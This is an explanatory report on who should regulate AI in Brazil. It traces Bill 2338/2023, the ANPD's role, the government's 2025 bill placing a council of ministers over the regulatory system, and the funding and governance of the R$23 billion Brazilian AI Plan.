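# The Brazilian government's positions on who should regulate AI, and the Brazilian AI Plan (PBIA)

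## The Senate's AI bill and the first disagreements inside the government, 2023–2024

Brazil has no general law on artificial intelligence. The closest to becoming one is Bill 2338/2023 (the AI bill), which the Senate passed on 10 December 2024 and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, is still considering. Much of the dispute over the bill is about which public bodies should write the detailed rules, inspect companies and fine them. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government has a stake in this because nearly all the bodies under consideration belong to the executive branch, which also invests in AI through the R$23 billion Brazilian AI Plan (PBIA).

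### The bill and the regulatory system

A commission of jurists wrote the first draft for the Senate in 2022, and Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco filed it as a bill in May 2023. A temporary committee worked on it for more than a year. Its rapporteur, the senator who rewrites the text and recommends how to vote, was Eduardo Gomes of the Liberal Party, former president Jair Bolsonaro's party. The official record, the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), dates the committee's decision to 5 December 2024 and the plenary's to 10 December. The plenary took no roll call, and three senators declared their opposition, as Congresso em Foco reported in *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs*.

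The bill grades AI systems by the harm they can do. It bans those of "excessive risk", including autonomous weapons, systems that use subliminal techniques to steer people's behaviour and, with exceptions, real-time facial recognition in public places. High-risk applications are legal but carry extra duties. The main one is an algorithmic impact assessment, which documents how a system could affect people's rights and how its operator will limit the damage. In its report of the vote, the left-wing news site Brasil de Fato listed autonomous vehicles, water and electricity supply, entrance exams, policing, health and education among the high-risk fields. The grade depends on how a system is used, so facial recognition is low risk when it unlocks a phone but high risk in mass surveillance.

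The bill creates the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA) to apply these rules. *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338* (Palma, 2025), a legal opinion for the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, describes how the system divides the work. The ANPD, Brazil's data protection agency, coordinates the system and issues general rules that bind all its members. Sector authorities, such as the Central Bank or the telecoms agency Anatel, write the specific rules for AI in their fields. The ANPD is also the residual regulator, with full responsibility for regulating activities that have no sector authority. The SIA also contains Cria, a council for cooperation among regulators, and Cecia, a committee of experts.

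Palma defends this arrangement against a single "super agency", arguing that no one body could have the knowledge or the budget to supervise uses as different as monitoring dams, reading clinical tests and managing road traffic. Palma also argues that industry could capture a single regulator more easily. Employers' confederations did not get seats in the SIA. In his last report before the committee vote, the *Complementação de voto* of December 2024, Gomes rejected an amendment that would have given them three seats, arguing that the system coordinates public bodies and does not represent interests.

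The Casa Civil, the Presidency's chief-of-staff ministry, coordinates the other ministries and settles the government's position on bills. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) coordinates the PBIA, and the Ministry of Management and Innovation in Public Services (MGI) runs digital government. The Justice Ministry covers consumer protection and federal policing. The Finance and Industry ministries handle economic policy, and Secom, the Presidency's communications secretariat, also works on policy for digital platforms.

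The ANPD stands somewhat apart from these, as a regulator with its own directors. During the Senate debate it was still the National Data Protection Authority. In 2025 it became an agency and also took on child-protection duties under Law 15.211/2025, on the safety of children and adolescents online. Agency status met a demand the ANPD had made in 2023, when it told senators that it could not take on more without the guarantees of independence that regulatory agencies have. The child-protection work, however, is a large new task for an institution that would have to build up its AI supervision at the same time.

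### The ANPD's case for itself

The ANPD made its case for regulating AI in July 2023, two months after Pacheco filed the bill, in an analysis that a consumer-law journal later reprinted. *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)* (Machado, Anjos et al., 2023) bases this case on the bill's overlap with the general data protection law (LGPD), which the ANPD enforces. The bill would let people demand an explanation of an automated decision and contest it, and the LGPD already lets them request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data. The bill's algorithmic impact assessment resembles the LGPD's data protection impact report. Both texts require companies to report serious incidents, and their penalties are nearly identical. High-risk systems also often use personal data, because they make decisions about credit, jobs, public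 security or health.

Machado and colleagues conclude from these premises that a new AI regulator, or any existing one other than the ANPD, would fragment regulation. Two bodies could issue rules on the same right. They could also punish one company twice for the same conduct, which would invite lawsuits. The European Union's data protection bodies had likewise recommended that data protection authorities regulate AI there.

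The bill and the LGPD do overlap, and the analysis found at least one conflict between them. The bill gave people the right to contest a decision only if it had relevant legal effects or a significant impact on them. The LGPD sets a lower threshold, and the bill did not mention the LGPD's article on the subject, so a person whose data an AI system had processed could not have known which test applied. Such a conflict shows that the AI regulator must work closely with the ANPD wherever personal data are involved, but not that the two must be the same body. Machado and colleagues partly concede this when they add that the ANPD would remain central to AI regulation even if the government chose another regulator.

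The ANPD presented its proposal to the Senate committee at a hearing on 24 October 2023 (Senado Federal, *9ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023). Miriam Wimmer, an ANPD director who had also sat on the commission of jurists, described a model with four parts. The executive would make AI policy, including the national AI strategy. A central regulator would interpret and apply the law. Sector regulators would meet in a permanent forum, and a consultative council would bring in society at large. Wimmer thought the usual contrast between centralised and decentralised regulation was mistaken, because the ANPD already had the final say on the LGPD and no sector regulator had lost its powers.

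Two other officials disagreed. Rodrigo da Silva Ferreira, data protection officer at the state mint, argued that risks differ so much between fields that a central body would create overlap even if it only coordinated. He said coordination was a job for the government, which has democratic legitimacy, not for a regulator's technical staff. (The government's own bill of December 2025 later proposed putting a council of ministers, the CBIA, at the top of the system.) Abraão Balbino e Silva, executive superintendent of Anatel, said that Anatel had needed 25 years to become the regulator it was, and that nobody could set up a body within a year that was able to inspect and follow all of AI. He preferred a law of principles and transparency rules that relied on Brazil's existing institutions. Anatel had a stake in the question, since Balbino also told the senators that it was working hard to equip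 itself for the digital world.

By April 2024 Gomes had written a hybrid system into his draft, with sector agencies under one coordinating authority, but he left the choice of that authority to the executive. The next month the ANPD responded with a list of amendments, *PL 2338* (2024), in which it endorsed the hybrid design and named itself as the most suitable coordinator. In a slight change of emphasis from 2023, the ANPD also pointed out that it was used to supervising organizations of all kinds, because the right it protects applies across the public and private sectors.

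The ANPD's amendments would have given the coordinator more than a coordinating role. The ANPD wanted the coordinator to have sole power to impose the law's sanctions, powers over AI that prevailed over those of other public bodies, and the final say within the administration on what the law meant. It also proposed deleting the clause that gave the coordinator full powers only in activities without a sector regulator, because officials would struggle to tell "full" from "partial" powers in practice. Instead, the coordinator would have to hear the sector regulators before making rules that affected their fields and before imposing the heaviest sanctions, such as suspending a system. This is a hybrid model for rule-making, but on sanctions and interpretation it comes close to the central regulator that Ferreira and Balbino had warned against.

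One objection to this claim is that most uses of AI involve no personal data, so expertise in data protection is the wrong expertise. Ferreira's example was the self-driving car, where the danger is a crash. Wimmer granted at the same hearing that AI incidents reach well beyond personal data, and the 2023 analysis claims only that high-risk systems frequently involve such data. The objection is weaker if sector authorities continue to regulate their own fields. Medical devices and telecoms networks already have regulators, while software that screens job applicants has no obvious one and would probably fall to the ANPD. That software works almost entirely with personal data. The objection remains strong against the powers the ANPD requested in May 2024, because they would give it the final say on what the law means, even in fields it does not know.

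The doubt about capacity is harder to answer, and some of the best evidence for it comes from the ANPD. In October 2023, Wimmer said the ANPD had less than three years of experience and that any wider mandate depended on strengthening the institution. In May 2024, the ANPD asked for permission to handle complaints in bulk, explaining that the public might otherwise expect a structure on the scale of the courts. It also asked that the coordinator's directors serve fixed terms, free of any ministry's control, because the coordinator would have to regulate the government's own use of AI.

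The bill the Senate passed makes the ANPD the coordinator of the SIA but not the only regulator. As Palma notes, one of the SIA's stated purposes is to reinforce the sector authorities' own powers to make rules and impose sanctions. The bill also kept the ANPD's residual role, despite amendments from Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus, who argued that it concentrated too much power. Gomes answered that the role only filled a gap. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), whose members come from government, business, academia and civil society, has since endorsed both the decentralised design and the ANPD as its coordinator.

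### The economic ministries join the talks

In November 2024 the disagreement shifted from who should regulate AI to how much should be regulated. Gomes had presented versions of his report in June and July, but none reached a vote. The National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta resisted the bill, Brasil de Fato reported.

The fullest account of what the government did next is an opinion article in Brasil de Fato by Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, researchers and members of the communication rights group Diracom. They write that the government had until then supported the bill discreetly, in an odd alliance with a senator from Bolsonaro's party. In the last days of November, just as the economic ministries and the Industry Ministry entered the negotiations, it began to press for a pared-down text. According to Valente and Martins, the government wanted to widen the exceptions,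 so that the bill's main duties would apply to fewer systems, and to close the list of high-risk applications, so that regulators could not add new ones later.

The first aim succeeded. On 28 November Gomes read out a new version, and his *Complementação de voto* of that date lists the changes. Lighter rules would now be available to projects that support industrial innovation or the development of national and regional production, and to public-interest projects that serve the priorities of industrial, science and technology policy. Read literally, that could cover much of what the government itself finances. The preliminary assessment, in which a company works out how risky its system is before release, became a good practice; it had been compulsory in the July draft, according to CGI.br's *PL 2338/2023*. Sector authorities gained a larger role in incident reports, the register of high-risk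 systems and the rules for impact assessments. Most of the provisions on workers disappeared, including measures against mass dismissals, according to Valente and Martins.

The second aim failed, and the list stayed open. In December Gomes defended the open list by appealing to industry's own interest. He argued that under a closed list, a company would gain an unfair advantage over competitors whose risky uses were listed if lawmakers had not foreseen its own. He did add a stricter requirement that regulators give reasons when they extend the list.

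It is uncertain how much the ministries influenced these changes. The timing and the wording on industrial policy are consistent with their influence, but Valente and Martins quote no official and say only that business may have influenced the ministries. Gomes credits several of the changes to senators. The optional preliminary assessment, for example, followed from an amendment by Mara Gabrilli that mainly concerned health care. His own reasons were legal certainty and room for innovation, and he presented the new text as a deliberate step away from Europe's precautionary approach. One of the largest concessions, removing internet platforms' systems from the high-risk list, came only in December, in response to amendments from Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas. Valente and Martins had named the platforms and Bolsonaro's supporters, not the ministries, as the opponents of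 the bill's duties for social networks.

Their sharpest criticism is that the government contradicted its own president. On 18 November, at the G20 summit that Brazil was hosting, Lula called for AI governance that "maximises the opportunities and mitigates the risks". Ten days later, they argue, his government was helping to dismantle a bill that could have made Brazil a model. The contradiction with Lula's words is slight, since an Industry Ministry official could have quoted the phrase about maximising opportunities to defend the changes. Gomes even cited the summit's final declaration in support of the weakened text. The criticism is stronger when applied to the government's conduct, because it was promoting AI governance abroad while, on this account, bargaining at home for a law with fewer obligations.

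Others in the governing camp did not always follow the ministries. After 28 November, two senators from Lula's Workers' Party, Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho, proposed amendments to guarantee human review when an automated system disciplines or dismisses a worker. Gomes rejected both, arguing that the debate should mature within the executive.

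## The government's own bill on the regulatory system, December 2025

On 8 December 2025, almost a year after the Senate's vote, Lula sent Congress a second AI bill with Message 1,845. Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance* records that the bill was introduced in the Chamber that day as Bill 6237/2025. The bill has only 14 articles, most of which set out who belongs to the SIA and what each member may do.

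The government had a constitutional reason to send a separate bill. Under Article 61 of the Constitution, only the President may propose laws that create ministries and other federal bodies. Bill 2338/2023 came from a senator, but its chapter on the SIA creates new bodies and gives duties to an existing federal agency. Brazilian lawyers call this a defect of initiative, and courts can strike down a law for it even after the President has signed it. In a January technical note, CGI.br (2026) gave this as the reason for the second bill. The ministers who proposed the bill did not mention the Constitution in their November 2025 explanatory note to Lula. They gave the more practical reason that the executive should itself propose how to organise for the work an AI law would require of it.

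The government kept most of the Senate's structure but put a council of ministers, the CBIA, on top. Copying the Senate's chapter into a government bill would have been enough to cure the defect. Marques Junior (2025), a director at the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, circulated the text four days later and asked for a legal opinion on it, pointing out that it altered the arrangements in Bill 2338. The government also changed the name of the Senate's "National System for AI Regulation and Governance" to a system for "Development, Regulation and Governance", and Article 3 lists what federal bodies may promote, from local production of components to Brazilian cloud services and AI models.

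The government's bill could not work without Bill 2338. It empowers regulators to set the format of impact assessments, punish breaches and add to the list of high-risk applications, but the general duty to carry out an assessment, the scale of fines and the initial list are in Bill 2338, not in the government's bill. The Chamber can attach bills on the same subject so that deputies examine them together. By 1 October 2026 it had attached 37 proposals to Bill 2338, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The government's bill is very probably one of them.

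Three ministers signed explanatory note number 859. Esther Dweck of the MGI signed on 29 November, Sidônio Palmeira of Secom on 4 December and Ricardo Lewandowski of the Justice Ministry on 8 December, the day the bill went to Congress. The MCTI and the Finance and Industry ministries did not sign. The signatures show who sponsored the final version, but they are weak evidence that the MCTI opposed the bill or had no part in it. The bill's pages also carry the reference of another note, number 803, which may have had other signatories, and the three ministers describe the text as the result of a dialogue among several federal bodies.

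### A council of ministers at the top

Article 1 makes the CBIA the highest body for formulating, coordinating and supervising national AI policy. Its members would be the heads of up to five ministries and the head of the ANPD, who would hold one of the six seats on a full council. The bill leaves the choice of ministries to a later regulation, so a president could steer the council towards industrial policy or the protection of rights without asking Congress. The bill also sets no voting rule, because the CBIA would write its own procedures.

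The Senate's text puts no such council above the ANPD.

Much of the CBIA's work would be ordinary policy-making. Under Article 2 it would set policies for economic development, digital sovereignty and social inclusion, commission statistics, and advise the President on changes to the law. Some of its powers, however, reach into regulation:

- It approves strategic guidelines for AI regulation, which the ANPD and the sector authorities are to implement.
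- It sets guidelines for coordinating the powers of the sector authorities.
- It can require a regulator to open a proceeding on whether to update the high-risk list.
- Under Article 9, regulators must observe its guidelines when they decide which obligations to relax or waive.

The CBIA must consult the other members of the SIA before it approves guidelines, but their comments do not bind it.

Article 9 is only one sentence, but it may be the part of the bill that matters most to companies. It would let ministers guide exemptions, so they could reopen the 2024 argument over wider exceptions at any time and would not need a majority in Congress to win it. The regulators would still define each exemption, which provides some protection.

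The council would also work with other public authorities to draw up guidelines on AI's effects on workers. Article 2 mentions job losses, safety at work, collective bargaining and retraining. Gomes had left this debate to the executive in 2024, and a year later the executive produced a list of subjects for future guidelines. The list does not include a guarantee of human review in dismissals.

### The regulators below it

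The ANPD no longer heads the system but keeps most of the regulatory work. Under Article 5, it issues binding general rules on what information companies must publish about their AI, how they carry out impact assessments and how they report serious incidents. It must consult the rest of the SIA first and publish its analysis of the replies. These rules apply across all fields, as in the Senate's text. The government did not grant the ANPD's 2024 requests for sole power over sanctions and the final say on the law.

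Article 5 gives the ANPD weaker powers over public bodies than it has over companies. The ANPD may ask a public body what data it used to train a high-risk system, and may then issue recommendations and technical notes. It also monitors whether federal bodies meet minimum standards of transparency. A company with a comparable system could face an audit, an order to reclassify the system and a sanction. Articles 6 and 8 might let the ANPD use those stronger powers on public bodies too, at least where no sector authority exists, but the bill does not state this explicitly.

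Article 6 keeps the ANPD as residual regulator, with full power to make rules, inspect and punish. The Senate's version, as Brasil de Fato quoted it, refers to economic activities, while the government's refers to "economic and social activities", which would more clearly include charities, clubs and other organisations outside the market.

Article 8 gives sector authorities the same powers in their own fields. They write the specific rules, audit high-risk applications, order impact assessments, receive incident records and run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision and adapted rules. They can also designate general-purpose models as of "material relevance", a category the bill does not define. The ministers stress in their explanatory note, which Marques Junior reproduced with the bill, that they are only giving AI duties to existing sector authorities,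 not creating new ones. But the bill does not list these authorities. The executive would decide, through an executive act, which bodies count and therefore which areas are left to the ANPD.

Article 7 governs additions to the high-risk list. Only a sector authority, the ANPD or the CBIA can start the process, although outsiders may petition them to. The regulator responsible for the field makes the final decision after analysing the likely effects, hearing the affected companies and people, and consulting the rest of the SIA. It weighs seven criteria, including harm to fundamental rights, to vulnerable groups and to children, and whether the damage could be repaired. If it adds the use, it must allow a transition period and avoid "abnormal or excessive" burdens. The list therefore stays open, as in the Senate's text, rather than closed, as the government had reportedly wanted in 2024.

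The government's bill keeps the acronyms Cria and Cecia for its two advisory committees but changes Cria's role. Previously a council of regulators, Cria becomes a Committee on Regulation and Innovation with members from civil society and business, especially organisations that use AI and people affected by it. Employers' confederations, which Gomes had kept out of the SIA, could therefore take part in it as advisers. Coordinating regulators is left mostly to the CBIA, though the ANPD may sign cooperation agreements. Cecia, the committee of experts, changes less. Its members must be independent of the sectors that the SIA regulates. Both committees can only advise, and the executive would decide who sits on them.

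### A bank's credit score and a shop's hiring tool

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to score loan applicants. The Central Bank supervises banks, so it would be the sector authority, provided the executive lists it as one. It would write the specific rules for such models, audit this one if necessary, and punish the bank for breaches. It would have to follow the ANPD's general rules, which would set the format of the impact assessment. Because the score uses personal data, the ANPD would also keep its powers under the LGPD. The bank could therefore still answer to two authorities over one refused loan, which is the duplication the ANPD had warned about in 2023. To address this, the bill provides for joint investigations and for agreements between the ANPD and the sector authorities on who does what.

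The CBIA could, for example, adopt a guideline on access to credit for poorer households, and the Central Bank would be expected to implement it. If credit scoring were not on the high-risk list, the council could make the Central Bank open a proceeding on whether to add it, but could not decide the outcome. The bill does not give the council any power to inspect the Central Bank, fine it or overturn a penalty.

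Suppose a chain of shops uses software to rank job applicants. Retail has no AI regulator, so the ANPD would do alone everything it shares with the Central Bank in the first case, from setting the general rules to imposing the fine. The CBIA would have the same formal powers as in the first case, and again no power over the individual case. It would probably have more to say, though, because its mandate includes guidelines on work, and it would be addressing a single regulator whose head sits on the council among ministers.

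In the second case, too, the regulator could change without a change in the law. The Ministry of Labour already inspects workplaces, and if the executive named it the sector authority for employment, oversight of the hiring tool would move from an agency with legal autonomy to a ministry.

### Coordination or control

One argument for a political council is that AI policy involves choices no technical body has a mandate to make, such as how much risk the country should accept in exchange for a domestic AI industry. Ministers, unlike a regulator's directors, answer to an elected president. The ANPD also has no authority over the Central Bank or Anatel, so if two regulators issue conflicting rules, someone else has to settle the matter. In their note, the three ministers add that the state has to promote AI and restrain its abuses at the same time, and must coordinate its own bodies to do both.

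The ministers on the council could have a conflict of interest, because their ministries finance AI projects, including those of the PBIA, and buy AI systems for public services. The council would issue guidelines to the agency that is supposed to check those systems. The ANPD had foreseen a version of this problem when it asked for fixed terms for the coordinator's directors.

The government's explanatory note never discusses the regulator's independence. The closest it comes is the claim that the division of powers guarantees a "harmonious and balanced" exercise of regulation, with the ANPD issuing general rules on the basis of the law. The bill itself offers a better defence, because regulators write the rules, decide what is high-risk and handle cases, while the council issues general guidelines after a consultation. *Lula redesenha o poder sobre a segurança digital* (Queiroz, 2026) points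 out that the ANPD also has functional, technical and decision-making autonomy under the LGPD.

The bill does not say what happens when the ANPD believes a guideline is wrong, and the value of its autonomy depends on the answer. Under Article 2, regulators are expected to implement the council's guidelines, but under Article 8 they need only take the council's guidance into account. The ANPD could refuse a guideline on data protection with some confidence, since the bill leaves its LGPD powers intact, but it would have a weaker basis for refusing one on AI that involves no personal data. The risk of ministers interfering in a particular company's case seems small, and the government would lose nothing by adding a clause that forbids it. The larger risk is gradual pressure through guidelines on exemptions, which are harder to challenge because they do not name anyone.

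Not all of civil society opposes the bill over the CBIA. CGI.br noted without objection that the council would rank above the ANPD, and it welcomed both bills for creating a diverse and collaborative system. It used most of its note to argue for a seat on the government's version of Cria.

On 3 December 2026, Lula issued Provisional Measure 1.405, which splits the Ministry of Justice and Public Security in two. This has made the ANPD's position a little less clear, because the LGPD links the agency to that ministry by name and the measure does not mention the agency. Queiroz thinks it will most likely stay with the Justice Ministry, which also takes over Abin, the federal intelligence agency. The ANPD would then share a ministry with a body whose handling of personal data has long been a natural concern for a privacy regulator. The new Ministry of Public Security will handle police technology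 and data sharing, and it could plausibly ask to be the sector authority for AI in policing, one of the high-risk fields in the Senate's bill.

### The Chamber in 2026

The Chamber had begun work on Bill 2338 well before the government's bill arrived. Congresso em Foco (2025) reported that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ordered a special committee in May 2025, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the centre-right Progressistas as rapporteur. Such committees normally last for 40 plenary sessions, but the Chamber can extend them.

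A vote seemed near in June 2026, but Motta ruled it out on 9 June. According to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, Ribeiro had not finished the report, and Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first. Any text that deputies change goes back to the Senate, which can restore its own version, so a Chamber vote without a deal might have achieved little.

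Lula then won a fourth term in the October election, but the next Congress will be less friendly to him. *Relator quer votar regulamentação das big techs ainda neste ano* (Grandi, 2026) reported that the rapporteur of another digital bill wanted a vote before the new members take office in 2027, because the opposition will have a majority among them. The government has the same reason to hurry with AI. On 19 November, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026) listed AI regulation among the government's priorities for the end of the year. Two weeks earlier, JOTA's *O que esperar do governo Lula na Pauta Digital* (2026) had predicted that the subject would return to the executive's agenda only in the next term.

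By 4 December the Chamber had still not voted on the AI bill. On 3 December it passed a different bill, on competition in digital markets, according to Brasil de Fato's *Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais* (2026). PB Agora's *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global* (2026) reports that Ribeiro spent part of that day in the United States, on a panel about AI law at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The legislative year ends on 22 December, which leaves little time for a committee report, a plenary vote and a return to the Senate.

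Ribeiro's public statements give some idea of the text that deputies may eventually see. In Lisbon in June, the rapporteur argued for a "living law" on AI. At a conference in Brasília on 11 November, he said that ordinary legislation could not keep pace with the technology and that governance needed flexible mechanisms for frequent updates (Borges, 2026, *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*). He added that humans should stay at the centre and should not delegate their own responsibilities to machines. These views are consistent with an open high-risk list, which both bills already have. They do not indicate whether Ribeiro will prefer the ANPD or a council of ministers at the head of the SIA, since either could make the updates.

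Lula may change the set of ministries from which the council would be drawn. In late November, his advisers told *Folha de S.Paulo* of plans for a ministry of digital government that would take over responsibilities now spread across the administration. *Saúde e ministério para a área digital do Planalto* (Correio do Brasil, 2026) lists Dweck as one of the possible ministers. *Lula avalia criar ministério com foco em governo digital* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reports that the ministry would also take in Serpro and Dataprev, the federal government's technology companies.

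A rival version was circulating at the same time. *Miriam Belchior ganha força para comandar supersecretaria digital de Lula* (Queiroz, 2026) described a "super-secretariat" attached directly to the President, possibly with the rank of a ministry. Miriam Belchior, who heads the Casa Civil, was the favourite to run it. It would focus more on strategic investment, including data centres and critical minerals, than on the government's own digital services.

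Reports of both ideas rely on unnamed sources, and Lula had not announced either by 4 December. Either body could join the CBIA without amending the government's bill, because the bill names no ministries. A digital-government ministry would represent the interests of a large user of AI on the council, and the super-secretariat would represent those of an investor in AI.

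## The Brazilian AI Plan and its connection with the regulatory system

While Congress debated the rules for AI, the government was drawing up the PBIA, a plan to spend money on it. The plan does not depend on either bill and has its own lead ministry and committee. However, it makes the federal government a large investor in AI and a large user of it, and the SIA would have to supervise many of the systems that the plan funds.

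### From the 2021 strategy to the 2025 text

Brazil already had a national strategy, the Brazilian AI Strategy (EBIA), which the MCTI issued in April 2021 under Bolsonaro. It set out ethical principles and suggested actions in nine areas. The Senado Federal's *Avaliação de Políticas Públicas* (2025), in which its science committee evaluated the EBIA and the PBIA together, found that the EBIA gave direction but set no quantified targets or clear deadlines. One of the EBIA's more concrete results was a network of ten applied research centres, which the MCTI created with CGI.br and São Paulo's research foundation.

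Lula asked for something more practical on 7 March 2024, at a meeting of the National Council for Science and Technology (CCT), which brings together ministers, scientists and business representatives. According to Jornal da Chapada (2024), he wanted a "genuinely Guarani", or home-grown, AI policy and told the members to make it feasible.

The drafting took four months. The MCTI held six workshops with 300 participants and more than 30 meetings with individual institutions. The drafting group included officials from the Casa Civil, the MGI and the Industry, Justice and Foreign ministries, as well as academics and the CNI, the industry confederation. The CNI was resisting the AI bill in the Senate while it helped write the government's spending plan.

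The CCT approved the proposal on 29 July 2024, according to the state technology company Serpro, and Lula received it at a national science conference the next day. Jornal da Chapada had expected him to sign a decree with the policy's guidelines at the event. The Senate's evaluation does not list such a decree among the policy's main legal bases. The PBIA remains a plan, and a later government could abandon it without asking Congress. The national scientific computing laboratory's AI institute (IIA-LNCC) announced the publication of the final text on 16 June 2025, in *Final Version* (2025).

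### The R$23 billion

The final text, MCTI's *AI for the Good of All* (2025), divides the money among five "axes" of longer-term work and a group of quick projects called immediate-impact actions.

| Part of the plan | Actions | Planned for 2024–2028 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate-impact actions | 27 | R$435.04 million | 1.9% |
| 1. Infrastructure and AI development | 13 | R$5.79 billion | 25.2% |
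| 2. Diffusion, training and qualification | 8 | R$1.15 billion | 5.0% |
| 3. AI for public services | 19 | R$1.76 billion | 7.6% |
| 4. AI for business innovation | 9 | R$13.79 billion | 59.9% |
| 5. Regulation and governance | 5 | R$103.25 million | 0.4% |
| Total | 81 | R$23.03 billion | 100% |

The final text lists credit, public funds and private partners as sources of funding but does not break down the amounts. The July 2024 proposal, CCT's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), does. Loans make up R$12.72 billion, or 55% of the total, and come mainly from the development bank BNDES and from Finep, the agency that runs the national fund for science and technology (FNDCT). The FNDCT would also provide R$5.57 billion in grants, and the ordinary federal budget R$2.90 billion. Private companies would add R$1.06 billion, state companies R$0.43 billion and other sources R$0.36 billion.

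Grants and budget money come to R$8.47 billion, about 37% of the plan. New public spending is at most this amount and probably less, because the budget share was a projection that the government has to confirm every year, and some of the grants pass through FNDCT programmes that already existed. The loans are not all new either, since the largest action, at R$9.1 billion, directs money towards AI from two programmes that finance the government's industrial policy, Nova Indústria Brasil.

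This affects how the plan compares with the public investment abroad that the CCT presented alongside it, including R$29 billion over seven years in Germany and R$14 billion up to 2030 in France. Brazil's headline total is well above the French figure, but its grants and budget money alone are well below it, although the CCT did not say how much of the French money was loans.

Grants and loans also fund different parts of the plan. An April 2025 table on the government portal gov.br lists the planned money for each action and how much of it comes from FNDCT grants. In the table, grants cover more than two thirds of the infrastructure axis but only about 8% of the business axis. The government would thus pay most of the cost of research computers and language models itself, while companies would mostly borrow.

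The 27 immediate-impact actions are meant to show results within about a year. They include a system to speed up diagnosis in the public health service (R$60 million) and a chatbot that gives farmers technical advice (R$85 million, for 1.5 million producers). Finep was already supporting ten of them. One of these ten, a R$92.5 million loan for a company's customer-service chatbots, equals more than a fifth of the budget for all 27 actions. The chatbots were already on the market when the CCT presented the plan.

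Between the proposal and the final text, the total budget and the amounts for each axis stayed the same. The number of immediate-impact actions fell from 31 to 27. The final list omits four projects of the state bank Caixa, including one to give its programmers GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant owned by Microsoft. The budget for immediate-impact actions did not change, but the MCTI did not explain where the money went.

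The loss of detail is a more serious change. In 2024 the CCT gave the cost, intended reach and responsible institution for each immediate-impact action, but the 2025 annexes give none of these. The MCTI also writes that each longer-term action has a measurable goal with a deadline, but the annexes list only "challenges" and "expected impacts". The goals appear outside the official plan. For example, *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, Valadares's presentation to senators, lists 27 new teacher-training laboratories and at least 5,000 university places in AI within three years.

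### Who runs the plan

The PBIA's top committee is CIT Digital, an interministerial body that advises the President on digital transformation and is governed by Decree 12.308/2024. In 2025 CIT Digital set up a working group, coordinated by the MCTI, to manage the plan. The group monitors progress, proposes changes and reports once a year to CIT Digital's executive committee and to the CCT.

In August 2025, Hugo Valadares, the MCTI director for digital innovation, listed its members as the Casa Civil, Secom, the MGI, the ministries of Finance, Industry, Education, Justice, Communications and Foreign Affairs, and five bodies that fund research or business. The ANPD was not on the list. The Senate's evaluation, four months later, mentions no new members, but it does not examine the membership.

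The plan includes a national data infrastructure, a unified education database and language models trained on Brazilian data, all of which raise questions that the ANPD deals with every day. It was reasonable to leave the ANPD out of the group, since a regulator that helps to choose projects may find it awkward to sanction them later, but it could have advised the group without voting on funding. The final text came out six months after the Senate had voted to make the ANPD the coordinator of the SIA. Its list of abbreviations still omits the ANPD, although it includes the Central Bank, the health regulator ANS and the cinema agency Ancine.

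### What connects the plan to the SIA

The plan's fifth axis is its closest link to the regulatory system. In the final text, the MCTI notes that Congress is debating Bill 2338. It promises five actions to support regulation: guides to responsible AI, a National Center for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI, an AI observatory that collects statistics, and two networks of experts, one for domestic governance and one for Brazil's part in international debates. The gov.br table lists R$40 million for the center and R$500,000 for the guides.

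None of the five actions is designed to strengthen the ANPD or a sector authority, although the ANPD warned the Senate in 2023 that it needed strengthening before it took on more work. This is stronger evidence of neglect than the 0.4% share, because rules cost far less than computers and a regulator's salaries come from its own budget, outside the plan. The transparency centre could help to fill the gap. It would study the risks of AI systems and make them easier to audit, and the ANPD would otherwise have to buy or build that expertise. But the centre would have no power to inspect anyone, and the MCTI does not say that it would work for the regulators. In August 2025 Valadares did not list it among the actions delivered or about to start.

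The government's SIA bill does not mention the PBIA or specify what happens to it, although the measures the bill allows federal bodies to promote overlap with the plan.

The bill could weaken the MCTI's position. The ministry now coordinates the plan and reports to a committee that can only advise. Under the bill, it would keep its programmes and its influence over the FNDCT, but the CBIA would set the policy that guides them, and the MCTI would not be guaranteed a seat on the CBIA. If the president included the ministry, he or she could have the CBIA adopt the PBIA as its own programme, and little would change. Otherwise, one group of ministers would decide AI policy while a different ministry ran the main AI plan.

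Bill 2338 would account for most of the effect on individual projects. Once in force, it would apply to all AI initiatives in Brazil, according to another Senado Federal document of 2025. One of the plan's immediate-impact actions is a system to predict which pupils and university students are likely to drop out. Education is among the high-risk fields, so the system would probably need an algorithmic impact assessment. If the Education Ministry ran it, the ANPD might be limited to the weaker powers it has over public bodies.

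Business projects might face lighter rules, because the R$9.1 billion action for industry closely matches the industrial innovation projects for which the Senate approved such rules in 2024. How much of the plan's largest axis is exempt from the ordinary duties would depend on how regulators define the exemption.

### The Senate's evaluation

One stated aim of the Senate's evaluation was to analyse how well the plan fits Bill 2338. The evaluation reports no specific conflict, but it doesn't compare the two clause by clause, which might have revealed one. Its main conclusion is that the EBIA and the PBIA lack legal stability because they rest on administrative acts, which leaves companies and local governments unsure what will last. The committee therefore urges Congress to pass the bill and the government to bring both documents into line with it. It also suggests that the applied research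 centres could independently check whether AI systems comply with the new law.

The evaluation is harsher on the management of the policy. It assessed the EBIA and the PBIA together on nine criteria and found eight partly met. It found the ninth, risk management, insufficiently met because the documents acknowledge ethical and operational risks but include no method for handling them and no plan for serious failures. It could not identify who is accountable for the results, or whether any coordinating body could veto a project, settle a dispute or make funding conditional on common standards.

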